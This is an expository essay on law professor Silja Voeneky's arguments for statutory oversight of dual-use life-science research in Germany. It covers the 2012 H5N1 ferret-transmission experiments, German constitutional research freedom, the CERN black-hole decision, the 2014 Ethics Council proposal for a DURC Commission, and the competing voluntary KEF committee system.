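# Silja Voeneky on dual-use research rules as a model for governing AI risk

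## Influenza experiments, research freedom and the first codes of conduct, to 2012

Silja Voeneky (also written Vöneky) is a professor of international law and the ethics of law at the University of Freiburg in Germany. Much of her work concerns research that scientists do for good reasons but that others could use to cause mass harm. She asks how far a state may limit such research, and whether scientists should set the limits through codes of conduct or a parliament should set them by statute. She first studied these questions in biology, where she came to think that codes are useful but need a law to support them. She later asked the same questions about artificial intelligence.

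According to the University of Freiburg's *Curriculum Vitae*, Voeneky wrote her doctorate on environmental protection in armed conflict, and in 2005 the Max Planck Society, a large German association of research institutes, appointed her to direct a group on the legitimation of ethical decisions in law. She then helped draft the society's 2010 rules on research risks, as the university's magazine uni'wissen (2015) reported. From 2012 to 2016 she sat on the German Ethics Council, which advises the federal government and parliament, and chaired its working group on biosecurity. The group examined the existing German codes, including the one she had helped draft. She now sits on the Max Planck Society's ethics council and has sat on the constitutional court of the state of Baden-Württemberg since July 2024.

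### The basic terms

Research is dual-use when it is done for peaceful ends but others could use its results to do serious harm. The Max Planck Society (2010) gave two examples from outside biology. Work against computer viruses can also help people spread them, and robots developed for peaceful purposes make military robots possible. The Society concluded that risks of misuse exist in most areas of research. A rule for all dual-use research would therefore cover most of science, which makes it difficult to draft one.

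Regulators therefore single out a much smaller class, called dual use research of concern (DURC), which covers life-science research whose results could be directly misused as weapons of mass destruction. An example is work that makes a vaccine ineffective against a dangerous pathogen. The German Ethics Council's *Biosecurity* (2014), the opinion that Voeneky's group prepared, estimated that Germany has fewer than ten such projects a year. This is a rough estimate based on a US review that had found ten. The Council assumed that Germany would have fewer because it spends less on research.

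A gain-of-function experiment makes a microorganism more harmful, more transmissible or able to infect new hosts, for example by adapting a bird virus so that it spreads between mammals.

Biosafety is protection against the accidental release of dangerous organisms, as when a laboratory worker carries an infection home. Biosecurity is protection against deliberate misuse, as when someone steals a culture or uses a published result to build a weapon. German uses one word, *Biosicherheit*, for both. Many precautions, such as locked doors, serve both purposes, but the two can conflict. If a journal withholds a finding for fear that terrorists will use it, the people who plan laboratory safety may never hear about it.

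### The influenza experiments and the government's commission

In 2012 two research groups, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, produced variants of the avian influenza virus H5N1 that could pass through the air between ferrets. The wild virus rarely infects people, and only after close contact with infected poultry or contaminated surroundings, but it often kills those it infects. The researchers wanted to know which mutations might let it spread more easily among humans, so that health authorities could prepare in case those mutations arose in nature.

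A dispute over publication followed. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity reviewed both manuscripts and first recommended withholding important methods and data. After a consultation, the World Health Organization supported full publication, with misgivings. Critics objected that public health and influenza specialists had dominated the consultation and few biosecurity experts had attended, making the result a foregone conclusion. The US board then reversed its position and accepted revised versions. Meanwhile, influenza researchers suspended work that could make avian influenza more dangerous, under a voluntary moratorium that ran from January 2012 to January 2013.

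Scientists had already carried out the experiments that the advisory bodies were debating, and the main question left was how much to publish. In *Ethikrat* (2014), an interview with the magazine of a German association critical of genetic engineering, Voeneky said that by the time of publication the knowledge is already in the world and can spread by other routes, so the decision about which research to fund matters more.

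In the summer of 2012, the German government asked the German Ethics Council whether existing law and codes of conduct, in science and in industry, were suitable and sufficient, and whether they gave funders an adequate basis for deciding on applications. According to the German Ethics Council (2013), the modified influenza viruses prompted the request. To answer it, the Council first had to establish how far the constitution lets the state interfere with research.

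### Research freedom and its limits

Article 5(3) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, guarantees freedom of research without stating any limit. The Federal Constitutional Court reads the guarantee as covering any "serious, planned attempt to establish truth", inside or outside universities.

Some lawyers have argued that the guarantee of research freedom protects only responsible research, which would leave reckless experiments unprotected. The German Ethics Council rejected that reading because the guarantee exists to keep inquiry open-ended and autonomous. If dangerous experiments remain protected, the state has to justify each restriction on them.

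The state can limit research freedom only to protect a good of constitutional rank. Article 2(2) of the Basic Law protects life and physical integrity, and Article 20a obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, including for future generations. Voeneky explained that German lawyers balance such goods against research freedom, except for human dignity, which cannot be weighed against anything.

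The test for that balance is proportionality. A limit on a right must serve a legitimate aim, be necessary for it and not do more harm than good. For example, a rule might require scientists to show a committee their plans before they alter a dangerous pathogen. Its aim, protecting life, is legitimate. It is necessary if nothing milder, such as a training course, would protect people as well. A court would then weigh the delay to a few projects against the deaths that an epidemic could cause. German law already provides for ethics committees in experiments on humans and in stem-cell research. Research in this field often protects health too, so a ban on all influenza research, which would also stop the work that produces vaccines, would be much harder to justify.

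European law is less protective. The European Convention on Human Rights does not mention research and protects it only as part of free expression under Article 10. Article 10(2) allows restrictions that are prescribed by law and necessary in a democratic society for many purposes, including national security, public safety, the prevention of crime and the protection of health. The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union names scientific freedom in words about as strong as the German ones, but Voeneky considered the actual protection much weaker, because the Charter builds on the Convention and on the constitutions of all the member states, many of which do not mention scientific freedom. A German statute that satisfies Article 5(3) should therefore be unlikely to violate the Convention.

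### The duty to protect and the CERN decision

Human rights law also obliges the state to protect people's life and health against harm by others. German constitutional lawyers derive this duty to protect from Article 2(2), and the European and international human rights treaties contain a similar one. The legislature has wide discretion over how to fulfil it. The German Ethics Council listed options ranging from an appeal to professional codes, through duties to notify or seek permission, to bans on research or publication. It thought that simple procedural rules could suffice where there was a general risk of misuse but no specific danger. The duty to protect therefore does not by itself settle whether Germany needs a statute on dual-use research.

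Misuse of a laboratory virus is also improbable in any given year, and nobody can quantify the probability. The leading German decision on risks of this kind concerns particle physics. A German woman living in Zurich feared that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European nuclear research organisation near Geneva, would create miniature black holes that would swallow the Earth. She wanted the courts to make Germany, a CERN member state, press for a cap on collision energy, at least until the warning had been empirically refuted. The Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up her complaint (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010). The judges found her "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about", as translated in the news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010).

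The Court reasoned that the greater the possible harm to life or health, the lower the probability at which the state must take protective measures. An event that could cause harm on an apocalyptic scale must be practically ruled out by science and technology. If experts seriously discuss a catastrophe as possible, or cannot fully rule it out, public authorities must take suitable precautions and stop any risky activity of this kind in which they themselves take part.

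The Court used the term residual risk for dangers that do not raise reasonable doubt of that kind. No one can rule out every imaginable chain of events with absolute certainty, and citizens of a technological society have to live with this because large-scale basic research would otherwise hardly be possible. The authorities still have to exhaust the available sources of knowledge and carry out an expert risk analysis. Judges check that they did so responsibly but do not substitute their own view of the science. In the CERN case, the government had met these requirements. Most physicists held that cosmic rays have always produced comparable collisions in the atmosphere without ill effect, while the dissenters claimed only that nobody had refuted their models.

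Voeneky has since cited the decision for the state's duty to assess risks even when their probability is low, and it supports her on that point. The case for protection is also stronger for pathogens than it was for black holes, because people have already attacked others with biological agents. uni'wissen lists the salmonella attack by the Rajneeshee cult in 1984 and the anthrax attacks of 2001. Those attacks used naturally occurring bacteria, so they reveal little about how likely someone is to misuse an enhanced virus, but they show that the worry is not purely hypothetical. How much the state must do after assessing the risk is a harder question. The Court will find a breach only if the authorities took no precautions, or took measures that were wholly unsuitable or fell far short of the goal. A government could plausibly argue that a working system of codes meets this low standard.

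### The precautionary principle

Voeneky and the Council also drew on environmental law to justify acting under uncertainty. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted by states at the 1992 United Nations Conference on Environment and Development, sets out the precautionary principle in its usual form. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

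How much the precautionary principle demands is contested. A strong version shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to carry out a risky activity, which stays forbidden until they have shown it to be safe enough. The German Ethics Council noted that this could block a great deal of research without any evidence of harm. It preferred a weak version, under which the state needs plausible grounds for expecting severe damage, but not proof, before it restricts anyone. The state and scientists must also investigate the risk, monitor the research and involve the public in the discussion. The CERN complainant had in effect asked for the strong version, and the Court had turned her down.

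The Rio text is about the environment, but the Council extended it to terrorists and viruses on ethical grounds. It reasoned that the usual method of multiplying the size of a harm by its probability fails here, because the probability of misuse depends on the intentions of strangers. Voeneky argued that "we" must therefore do everything justifiable to reduce the risk, even without knowing how large it is, above all where the damage could be catastrophic. She was also wary of talk about making societies more resilient, since it can become an excuse for doing less about prevention.

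### The codes of 2008 and 2010

German science had two main sets of rules on misuse when the influenza papers appeared. The older was the April 2008 code of conduct (*Verhaltenscodex*) of the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's central research funder. It covered only highly pathogenic microorganisms and toxins. It adopted the US National Research Council's list of seven kinds of sensitive experiment, which included work to make pathogens more transmissible. Applicants for funding were to raise any dual-use problem in their proposals without being asked. Reviewers would assess these statements and advise the DFG's review boards, which could set up a working group for difficult cases or involve the DFG's senate.

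The DFG was more worried about too much restriction than too little. It wanted research on these organisms to be restricted as little as possible and to remain publishable in peer-reviewed journals. It gave reviewers no criteria for weighing risk against benefit. The German Ethics Council later concluded that the DFG's own code would in principle have allowed it to fund gain-of-function experiments like those on avian influenza, unless a review board decided otherwise in the particular case.

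The Max Planck Society's senate approved its rules on 19 March 2010, about a month after the CERN decision. A working group on security and defence research had drafted them, mindful that the society's predecessor, the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, had done research for the National Socialist regime. The rules cover every discipline. Before starting a project open to misuse, scientists should assess what others might do with the results. They should then reduce the risks before and during the work, for instance by choosing partners carefully or tightening computer security. They should also document these risks and inform the society's ethics commission or the responsible vice-president before the research begins.

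The Max Planck Society's rules on publication went well beyond the DFG's. Its scientists may delay a paper, leave out the parts most open to misuse or share them only with certain people, and in extraordinary cases publish nothing. As a last resort, they should give up a project whose risks are disproportionate or uncontrollable, even if the law permits it. An ethics commission, with three permanent members elected by the society's scientists, can examine a project at the request of anyone working on it or other staff with a justified interest. The commission decides by majority but only issues a recommendation.

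Neither text was law. The Max Planck Society wrote that its rules "do not constitute enforceable national law", though they apply to everyone who works at its institutes or with its resources. The DFG addressed all scientists, but its procedure could cover only those who applied to it for funding. A university scientist with other funding was subject to neither body's oversight, though a university could adopt rules of its own, as Kiel did with the Max Planck text. The codes could still have legal effects for the scientists they covered. An employer might enforce them through employment law, and a court might treat a scientist who ignored a stated precaution as negligent. Voeneky told uni'wissen that the key factor was how institutions implemented the codes.

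The introduction to the 2010 Max Planck rules argues that even very detailed legislation could not keep up with risks that differ from field to field and change quickly, and that comprehensive state regulation of research would conflict with the constitution. This seems at odds with Voeneky's call for a statute in 2014, but it is weak evidence that she changed her mind. She was one member of a drafting group, and the passage concerns comprehensive regulation of research in general, which leaves room for a narrow law on a handful of projects.

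People already disagreed about whether the codes worked when the German Ethics Council questioned nine experts in April 2013. Elisabeth Knust, vice-president of the DFG, told the council that the review of misuse risks before funding was effective. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt thought pure self-regulation was wrong for science, because people who seek new knowledge will always be reluctant to turn a project down. There was little evidence to settle the question, and a year later Voeneky said that nobody knew how the existing codes affected scientists' behaviour.

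## The 2014 Ethics Council opinion and Voeneky's case for a law

The German Ethics Council concluded that codes of conduct needed to be backed by a statute. Voeneky presented the Council's recommendations to Johanna Wanka, the federal research minister, and Hermann Gröhe, the federal health minister, in a statement in Berlin on 7 May 2014, *Pressekonferenz zur Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Biosicherheit“* (2014).

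The Council had found many German and European rules on laboratory safety but no coherent set of rules against misuse. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons, but states did not design it to govern peaceful research that others might misuse. Some rules that did apply had odd results. Voeneky pointed out in *Bioterrorismus im 21. Jahrhundert, Wissenschaftsfreiheit und Demokratie* (2015), the text of a lecture, that export law required a permit to publish sensitive findings in a journal outside the EU but not in one inside it.

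### The five recommendations

The German Ethics Council's first recommendations aimed to raise awareness. It wanted universities to teach biosecurity in life-science degrees, and research institutions that did dual-use work to train their staff regularly.

The Ethics Council's second recommendation was a national code of conduct on biosecurity. Universities, research institutes and scientific associations would write it together, and every relevant research facility, public or private, would expressly adopt it. The code would require scientists to check whether a less risky method could answer the same question, and to abandon a project whose risks they could not justify. Voeneky hoped that drafting the code would make scientists think about misuse.

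Third, funders should support DURC only if the lead scientist has agreed to follow the code, and should refuse any project that a new national body, the DURC Commission, has voted against.

The fourth recommendation was for a law that would define DURC, set up the DURC Commission and require scientists to consult it before starting such work. Every four years the government would report to parliament on whether the procedure was effective and whether Germany also needed a system of permits.

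Finally, the Council wanted Germany to press for a uniform international definition of DURC and, in time, an international agreement on the limits of dual-use research in the life sciences. As a first step, it suggested a soft-law declaration by the World Health Organization or UNESCO. Voeneky later cited UNESCO's 2005 declaration on bioethics as a model for this. She did not want strict German rules to push risky research into other countries.

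### Which projects the law would cover

Scientists must be able to determine whether a law of this kind applies to them. The Council proposed a definition in three layers, each easier to change than the one above it.

The statute would define DURC in general terms, as life-science work whose foreseeable results others could directly misapply to damage public health and safety or essential natural resources. Below the statute, an ordinance would name ten groups of experiments. They include work intended to make an agent more harmful or transmissible, let it infect new hosts, make vaccines or drugs less effective against it, make it harder to detect, or recreate an eradicated agent. As a third layer, the DURC Commission would draw up and update a list of especially dangerous agents.

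In Voeneky's account, an experiment from the ten groups counts as DURC only if it uses a listed agent. This rule does not fit the group that covers the creation of entirely new dangerous agents, because no list could contain them in advance.

Critics objected that lists are crude and leave gaps. Voeneky replied that nobody had yet developed a convincing alternative. Under the Council's proposed code, scientists were also to inform the DURC Commission of projects with comparable risks that fell outside the definition, which would have closed part of the gap. The Council printed three existing lists for comparison, from the German War Weapons Control Act, a draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention and US policy, but did not settle on a list of its own.

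The Council had also discussed banning certain experiments, such as those that make influenza viruses more dangerous, but chose a procedure instead. Voeneky explained in her 2014 interview that a ban has to describe the forbidden act very precisely, so it can miss experiments that scientists devise later, and that a rule on fast-moving research could be out of date within six months. A commission that applies criteria set by parliament can judge experiments that the drafters never imagined. She also considered bans the most intrusive option, because funders stop supporting a whole field once part of it is illegal.

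### A gain-of-function proposal under the scheme

Suppose a virologist at a German university applies to the DFG for funding to find out which mutations would let a strain of H5N1 spread through the air between mammals.

Under the proposed law, a researcher who planned to make H5N1 more transmissible would first have to check whether her project was dual-use research of concern (DURC) and document the result. If the DURC Commission had put H5N1 on its list, the project would qualify, and she would have to consult the commission before starting. A company scientist with the same plan would have the same duty, which the existing codes could not impose.

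The commission would include life scientists, security experts and people from civil society with knowledge of biosecurity. It would mainly assess whether the expected benefits justified the risks, paying particular attention to whether the project carried an unreasonably high risk to life, health or the environment. Voeneky saw a deontological element in this, because it treats some risks as wrong to impose whatever the benefits. The commission would also look for safer ways to reach the same goal, and might suggest, for example, that the virologist work with a weakened strain.

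If the commission voted against the project, the DFG should not fund it. If it voted in favour, the DFG would write any conditions into the grant. An officer at the university would monitor the work, and the virologist would have to keep the commission informed of her results. The commission could also advise her on whether to publish them in full.

Voeneky argued that a favourable vote would benefit scientists too, since they could be sure their project was ethically justified and would be free of any liability. The claim about liability goes too far, because the Council's recommendations contain no such exemption and an advisory vote on a plan would hardly protect someone who then carried it out carelessly.

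Some Council members, including Voeneky, wanted a stricter test for experiments like this one. If a project was likely to make a microorganism so harmful that its escape could cause a serious epidemic in humans, the commission would have to presume that the potential damage outweighed the potential benefit. The scientist could overcome this presumption only by showing that a direct, concrete and preponderant benefit in protecting human life and health was probable. Voeneky's reason was that these experiments create a new danger to the public.

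Other members preferred to judge each project individually. They gave more weight to research freedom and the possible benefits of science. They also saw little point in singling out one type of experiment, because there were few DURC projects and all involved potential weapons of mass destruction.

The choice between the two tests could well decide the virologist's case. She might hope that knowing the mutations will one day help health authorities recognise a dangerous strain in poultry. A commission that simply weighed risks and benefits could accept that hope if her laboratory was secure. Under the stricter test, she would need evidence that the benefit was probable, for instance that surveillance laboratories were ready to use her results. The Council noted that such outcomes are hard to predict in basic research, so the stricter test would probably stop many such experiments.

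### Whether the commission could forbid research

In the 2014 interview, Voeneky said that the commission could forbid individual projects ("einzelne Projekte untersagen kann") if the risks predominated, but in 2015 she wrote that it would only advise.

The text of the opinion supports the 2015 version. The German Ethics Council proposed that the commission hold a consultation ending in a vote, but its proposed legislation would not make it illegal to go ahead after a negative vote. Only some Council members wanted to also require a permit from a federal authority such as the Robert Koch Institute, the national public health institute. If the commission could already forbid projects, that requirement would have been largely redundant, and so would asking every four years whether to introduce permits.

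The interview makes sense as a description of what would usually happen. Most life scientists depend on outside money, so a project that no funder may support will rarely take place. Voeneky made this point in 2015, writing that an advisory role was enough because it could already have a de facto binding effect ("faktische Bindungswirkung"). The German Ethics Council (2014) also blurred the distinction in its press release, where it spoke of making funding depend "on approval by a new DURC Commission".

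Controlling research through funding had a legal advantage, because the Council held that refusing a grant does not in principle restrict research freedom. Funders would therefore not have to justify each refusal against that right, although they would have to treat applicants equally. But a company that paid for its own research could consult the commission, receive a negative vote and lawfully carry on. The Council addressed the funding ban to funders and did not include it among its proposed legal rules, so the ban would have depended on their cooperation unless parliament wrote it into the statute.

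### Why one commission

Voeneky expected the commission to receive about ten projects a year, close to the opinion's estimate. In 2015 she attributed the figure to a 2013 personal communication from the DFG.

She used this number to argue for a single national body. Some people had proposed a commission at every university, but most of these would rarely have a case to review. They would also struggle to find security experts, and they might judge similar experiments by different standards. A single commission could study each project closely and still decide quickly. She also used the small number to answer the objection that the law would burden science, since almost no researchers would ever have to deal with the commission.

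Voeneky's argument is stronger than the estimate it is based on. The number of qualifying projects depends on the list of agents, which the Council left open, and on how honestly and carefully scientists classify their own work. But even if there were several times as many cases, one commission could probably handle them, and the need for consistent standards would be greater.

Others wanted to extend the remit of the Central Committee on Biological Safety, which assesses work with genetically modified organisms. Voeneky objected that the committee had no biosecurity experts and that its legal basis, the Genetic Engineering Act, does not cover all DURC.

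The interviewer objected that scientists on such commissions tend to decide in favour of research. Voeneky agreed that the commission must not become a fig leaf, and said that filling 90 per cent of its seats with natural scientists would be inappropriate. However, the commission's independence would have depended largely on its exact composition and voting rules, which the Council left to parliament.

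### The argument from precaution

Voeneky used precaution to argue that the state must do something about misuse, and legitimacy to argue that it must do so by statute.

In her 2015 lecture, Voeneky observed that it would be irrational to try to eliminate the risk of every dangerous activity, such as driving, because a ban would do more harm than good, but just as irrational to treat an unlikely event as impossible. Past attacks with biological agents show that the probability of misuse is above zero, and if the agent can spread around the world, the consequences may be catastrophic. Once we know this, she argued, we should take measures to reduce the risk as a precaution, and the fact that nobody can put a number on the probability is not ethically decisive.

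Where the damage could be catastrophic, as with a virus that could cause a pandemic, she went further, considering it rational to reduce the risk as far as possible or even eliminate it. In English the same year, she wrote more bluntly that one should strive for zero risk.

The argument for taking some measures is persuasive, and its conclusion is modest. The aim of zero risk is harder to defend. The only certain way to prevent the misuse of an enhanced virus is never to make one, yet the scheme Voeneky supported would allow such an experiment if its benefits were large and likely enough. She must therefore have meant zero risk as a goal, not a condition for every project.

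The German Ethics Council noted that giving up research can also be dangerous, because it may leave a country without the tests or treatments it needs in an outbreak. For the same reason, the Council was cautious about the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It accepted that following the rule can be justified when a catastrophe threatens. But the rule gives paradoxical results when two options could do similar harm and one offers far greater benefits. Influenza research may be such a case, because a pandemic could arise in nature even if no one does the experiment.

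In 2015, the philosopher of biology Thomas Reydon made the more basic objection that the precautionary principle is of no use in biosecurity. If scientists do not know how likely a modified bacterium is to survive outside the laboratory, precaution justifies temporary safeguards until they understand the risk and can replace them with better-founded ones. But the uncertainty about deliberate misuse concerns terrorists' intentions and world politics, and studying the bacterium cannot remove it.

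Reydon found that none of the usual versions of the precautionary principle helped. The strong version requires proof that nobody will ever misuse a result, which no one can provide. The weak version merely permits safeguards. A moderate version, which Reydon thought the Council had mostly adopted, requires safeguards but does not specify which ones. In his view the state already has sufficient grounds to act without the principle, because there is good reason to think that misuse is a real danger and the state has a duty to protect its citizens.

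Reydon's objection does little to weaken Voeneky's conclusion, since he agreed that protective measures are justified. She had also derived that conclusion from the state's duty to protect life and health, so she could drop the precautionary principle and keep most of her case. The principle may also be more useful than Reydon allowed. He assumed that the danger of misuse was real enough, but some critics of regulation told the Council that it was too abstract to justify restrictions on research. Under the principle, the state need not wait for proof of the danger before acting, which answers their objection.

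Reydon was right, however, that the principle does not tell a government which measures to choose. A country could respond to the same danger with better training, a voluntary code or a statute. He suggested collecting precedents, because he thought biosecurity cases differed too much for general rules. A single commission that kept a record of its decisions would be well placed to do this.

### The argument from legitimacy

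Voeneky's reasons for preferring a statute begin with the practical weaknesses of the existing codes, above all their limited reach and weak enforcement.

She then distinguished two possible sources of authority for such rules. A rule has output legitimacy if it solves the problem it addresses. Codes might have this, but Voeneky again pointed to the lack of evidence. A rule has democratic legitimacy if it can be traced to an act of parliament. Neither the German research codes nor the commissions that drafted them had such a basis.

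A code can acquire democratic legitimacy if parliament gives it a place in the law. Voeneky's example was the German Corporate Governance Code, a set of standards for listed companies. The Stock Corporation Act requires these companies to declare whether they comply with the code. The Council's plan would have tied the biosecurity code to a statute in a similar way, because the DURC Commission would have applied criteria that also appeared in the code.

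Voeneky argues that parliament has to be involved because the rules balance fundamental rights against each other. In her view, scientists should not alone decide the limits of their own freedom when other people bear the risk. A statute would also protect the scientists. The German Ethics Council noted that lawyers disagree about whether research organisations exercise state power when they issue codes. If they do, a code that restricts research needs a basis in statute, and the existing codes had none.

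The argument that compulsory rules must come from parliament is strong. A duty to submit research plans to a commission limits research freedom even if the commission only gives advice, so it needs a law. But the argument does not show that Germany needed compulsory rules. For that, Voeneky and the Council relied on the claim that codes alone would fail, which the Council could support only with experience in Germany and other countries and the opinion of most biosecurity experts. Nobody had evidence that a DURC Commission would reduce misuse either, which is a good reason to review the rules every four years.

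*The dual use of research ethics committees* (2018) describes the Council's plan as one of two partly competing proposals for Germany. The other came from the DFG and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences. In June 2014, a month after the Council published its opinion, they issued a joint code and argued that the code was enough without a statute.

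## The research organisations' voluntary system, 2014 to 2026

The DFG and the Leopoldina agreed with the German Ethics Council that scientists needed rules on misuse and someone to advise them, but they wanted the scientific community to provide both itself. In *Wissenschaftsfreiheit und Wissenschaftsverantwortung* (2014), they adapted the Max Planck Society's 2010 rules to cover all of German science. They also asked every research institution to write its own ethics rules and set up a committee for ethics in security-relevant research (KEF, from the German name) to advise its scientists.

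### The case for self-governance

The two organisations argued that scientists know their own fields best, notice new problems early and can change their rules quickly. They expected specialised committees to handle the risk of misuse better than legislation in many cases, because research moves fast and the risk is hard to estimate.

Peter Strohschneider, then president of the DFG, gave a further reason at a symposium in Halle in November 2014, whose proceedings appeared as Leopoldina's *Freiheit und Verantwortung der Wissenschaft* (2015). Psychological research can improve therapy but also make interrogation or torture more effective. Studies of Arabic help linguists understand how languages work and help programmers write surveillance software. Lawmakers, as outsiders, can hardly draw a boundary within such fields. Scientists choose what to study and publish, so Strohschneider wanted them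 to bear the responsibility.

This is a strong argument against a law for all of science, but the Ethics Council had not proposed one. Strohschneider himself accepted that legal limits might be possible where the risks of research are clear, as in parts of the life sciences. He named computer science among the fields where limits are much harder to draw.

The symposium's closing panel discussed whether self-commitment was enough. Voeneky, a panellist, repeated that nobody had data on this. She thought codes could work well, and cited the World Medical Association's Helsinki Declaration on research with human subjects, which greatly influences doctors although it is not law. But she said that German and European legislators had not relied on self-commitment to prevent laboratory accidents, and states had not relied on it to prevent biological weapons. She added that the Federal Constitutional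 Court requires parliament itself to decide matters essential to basic rights, which in her view include high-risk research.

Thomas Mettenleiter, president of Germany's federal animal health institute, described a case in which self-control had worked. About 15 years earlier, the DFG had approved a proposal of his that included finding out why a herpesvirus of pigs, which kills most other mammals, does not infect humans. He then decided that he would rather not know, and dropped the question. The moderator remarked that the DFG would not have noticed the problem. A less careful scientist would therefore have had the money to go on. The case predates the DFG's 2008 code, so it is weak evidence of how well the later system would have worked.

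Lars Schaade of the Robert Koch Institute raised a harder problem for Voeneky. He thought the most worrying experiment of recent years was one that had made the mousepox virus much more dangerous, and no list of dangerous agents would have included it. Voeneky replied that parliament should decide what belonged on the list, but that helps only after someone has recognised the danger. Mettenleiter argued that only scientists on site could catch such surprises, which is probably the best reason to have local committees. It doesn't justify doing without a law for experiments whose danger is already clear, and Voeneky wanted both the committees and a law.

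Andreas Barner, head of the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, said that if one scientist drops a dangerous experiment, another will probably do it. He would rather it were done in Germany or Europe under good safety conditions. This is an argument against bans, but a much weaker one against a duty to consult a commission.

The two sides disagreed less than their publications suggested. Alfons Bora, a sociologist of law who had helped write the DFG and Leopoldina recommendations, described regulation as a pyramid with persuasion and committees at the base and formal law at the tip. He agreed that only a statute could forbid research, and thought that small institutions might welcome a central commission they could ask for advice. Voeneky warned against assuming that codes are always friendly to science and laws hostile. She said that the Max Planck code had "teeth", and that scientists needed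 a right to be heard under a code too.

### Trute's constitutional criticism

Hans-Heinrich Trute, a professor of public law in Hamburg, objected in 2015 that both camps gave up research freedom too easily. He distinguished the dangers of an experiment itself, such as the escape of a virus, from the danger that someone else will misuse the findings. The state may take precautions against an escape, and Trute accepted that expert commissions could help. But he thought the state could almost never stop research to prevent new knowledge, because nobody knows beforehand what an experiment will reveal and the harm depends on what unknown people later decide to do. He knew of no forecast with a realistic scenario of a terrorist attack.

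Trute especially criticised the stricter test that Voeneky and some other Council members favoured for gain-of-function experiments. He thought it unfair that a mere possibility of misuse should count against scientists while they had to show a direct and concrete benefit. But the test also covers accidental escapes, and he accepted precautions against those.

Trute also denied that the state could avoid the constitution by working through grants. He argued, against the Council, that many scientists depend so heavily on outside money that the conditions attached to it can restrict their freedom. He applied the same reasoning to codes for which the state is responsible. This was a problem for the DFG, which gets almost all its money from public funds.

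Voeneky's argument from legitimacy offers an answer, because if codes and funding conditions restrict a basic right, that is a reason for parliament to set the limits. The argument does not settle how much evidence of danger parliament would need. The CERN decision does not directly answer Trute on that question, because it concerned the risks of an experiment itself and not misuse by others.

### How a project reaches a committee

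The DFG and the Leopoldina created a Joint Committee to put their recommendations into practice. It first met in February 2015 and usually has 12 researchers from different disciplines. Its current members include a peace researcher, a machine learning specialist and Schaade. The committee supports the local KEFs but leaves individual cases to them, according to Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert (2024) in its fifth report, *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation*. If a case is too difficult for a KEF, the Leopoldina can appoint a temporary expert group.

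Most institutions have a permanent committee as their KEF, while some rely on a single commissioner or convene a committee only when a case arises. Fifteen Bavarian universities share a committee. The University of Mannheim gave the task to its existing ethics committee, which calls in two additional experts.

Suppose again that a university virologist wants to make H5N1 more transmissible between mammals. Under the Joint Committee's model rules, she should consult the KEF before she starts if the project carries significant security-relevant risks. She normally has to recognise those risks herself. Mettenleiter had worried about this in 2014, because a project reaches a committee only if the scientist thinks it is dangerous.

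The KEF then considers whether someone could obtain the same results from published work, how likely direct misuse is, how much damage it could do, whether there are countermeasures, and what harm might follow if nobody did the research. DFG and Leopoldina's *The Handling of Security-Relevant Research in Germany* sets out these questions. The KEF can approve the project, suggest conditions such as a safer method or a shortened publication, ask to see it again later, or advise against it.

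The KEF cannot forbid the project, and the virologist remains responsible for the decision. If she ignores a negative vote, the consequences depend on her employer and her funder. The DFG asks applicants who see a direct risk of serious misuse to explain why the benefits justify the risk. If her university requires scientists to consult its KEF, she should attach the KEF's opinion to her application, so the DFG's reviewers would see the negative vote.

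The federal research ministry has made the code compulsory for some applicants. In calls for international projects on the bioeconomy and quantum technology, it requires them to follow the 2014 recommendations and to consult a KEF if their institution has one. Voeneky had expected her proposed commission to gain practical force through funding in much the same way. A company that pays for its own research can still ignore the system, since the DFG and the Leopoldina wrote their recommendations mainly for publicly funded science.

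### What the committees have decided

By September 2024, Germany had at least 122 KEFs or similar bodies, which advised more than 300 institutions. Between 2016 and 2023 they considered at least 124 cases and advised outright against nine.

The Joint Committee's latest survey covers 2022 and 2023. The committee wrote to 142 contact persons at research institutions and organisations, and 72 replied. Their institutions had 59 KEFs, of which 11 had advised on a total of at least 30 projects. Seven of these projects were in biology, six in engineering and two in computer science. The contact persons named no subject for the other 15 and often gave few details, probably to protect confidentiality, so it is unclear whether any of the projects involved AI. The DFG and the Leopoldina regard AI as part of the KEFs' remit. One of their teaching cases is a deep-learning system that predicts people's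 sexual orientation from photographs, which a government could use to persecute them.

The KEFs approved at least seven of the 30 projects without conditions and 11 with conditions, and advised against two. Both refusals concerned the people behind the research. One KEF considered an energy project an arms collaboration, and another objected to Chinese partners who work with the Chinese military.

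In biology, the committees mostly tried to make the work safer. One condition was that scientists working with potentially pandemic pathogens bring risky results back to the KEF before publishing them. Some KEFs advised against creating previously undescribed pathogen variants, or recommended stricter laboratory precautions than the state authority required. Such advice is the best evidence in favour of the voluntary system, because it goes beyond what the law requires.

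The figures cannot show whether the system prevents misuse or whether scientists followed the committees' advice. Nobody knows how many risky projects never reached a KEF, and the number could be large. Contact persons put the visibility of their own KEF at under 50 per cent on average. Only about 7 per cent of votes were negative, which could mean that scientists rarely propose unacceptable projects, that the committees are lenient, or that people with doubtful projects stay away.

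The survey supports one of Voeneky's predictions, that most local commissions would rarely have a case. About four-fifths of the KEFs surveyed reported none in two years. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert acknowledged that institutions often lack ways to keep the expertise they gain. Voeneky's worry about uneven standards also has some support. In *Klausurwoche Dual Use und Missbrauch von Forschungsergebnissen (DUMFE)*, the final report of a project at the Jülich research centre, Heinrichs and Ergin Aslan found that research ethics had no uniform criteria for security-relevant research and that local rules were often opaque. The project produced a guide for KEFs, which several universities requested before it was published.

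The broad scope of the KEFs is, however, an advantage over the Council's plan, because a commission limited to the life sciences would never have seen the engineering and computer science projects.

### Salloch's objection

Sabine Salloch, a medical ethicist at Greifswald, asked in *The dual use of research ethics committees* whether a profession can police this kind of risk at all. More cases and better guidance would not remove this problem. Professional ethics mainly governs how members of a profession behave, such as how doctors treat patients in a trial, but the people most likely to misuse research are outsiders. Members of research ethics committees know about biology, law and ethics, but usually not about terrorism, and security agencies may be unwilling to share secrets with them. Scientists also have an interest in letting research go ahead, since their careers depend on new results.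 Salloch concluded that committees should continue to advise and educate scientists, but that high-risk research also needs legal oversight.

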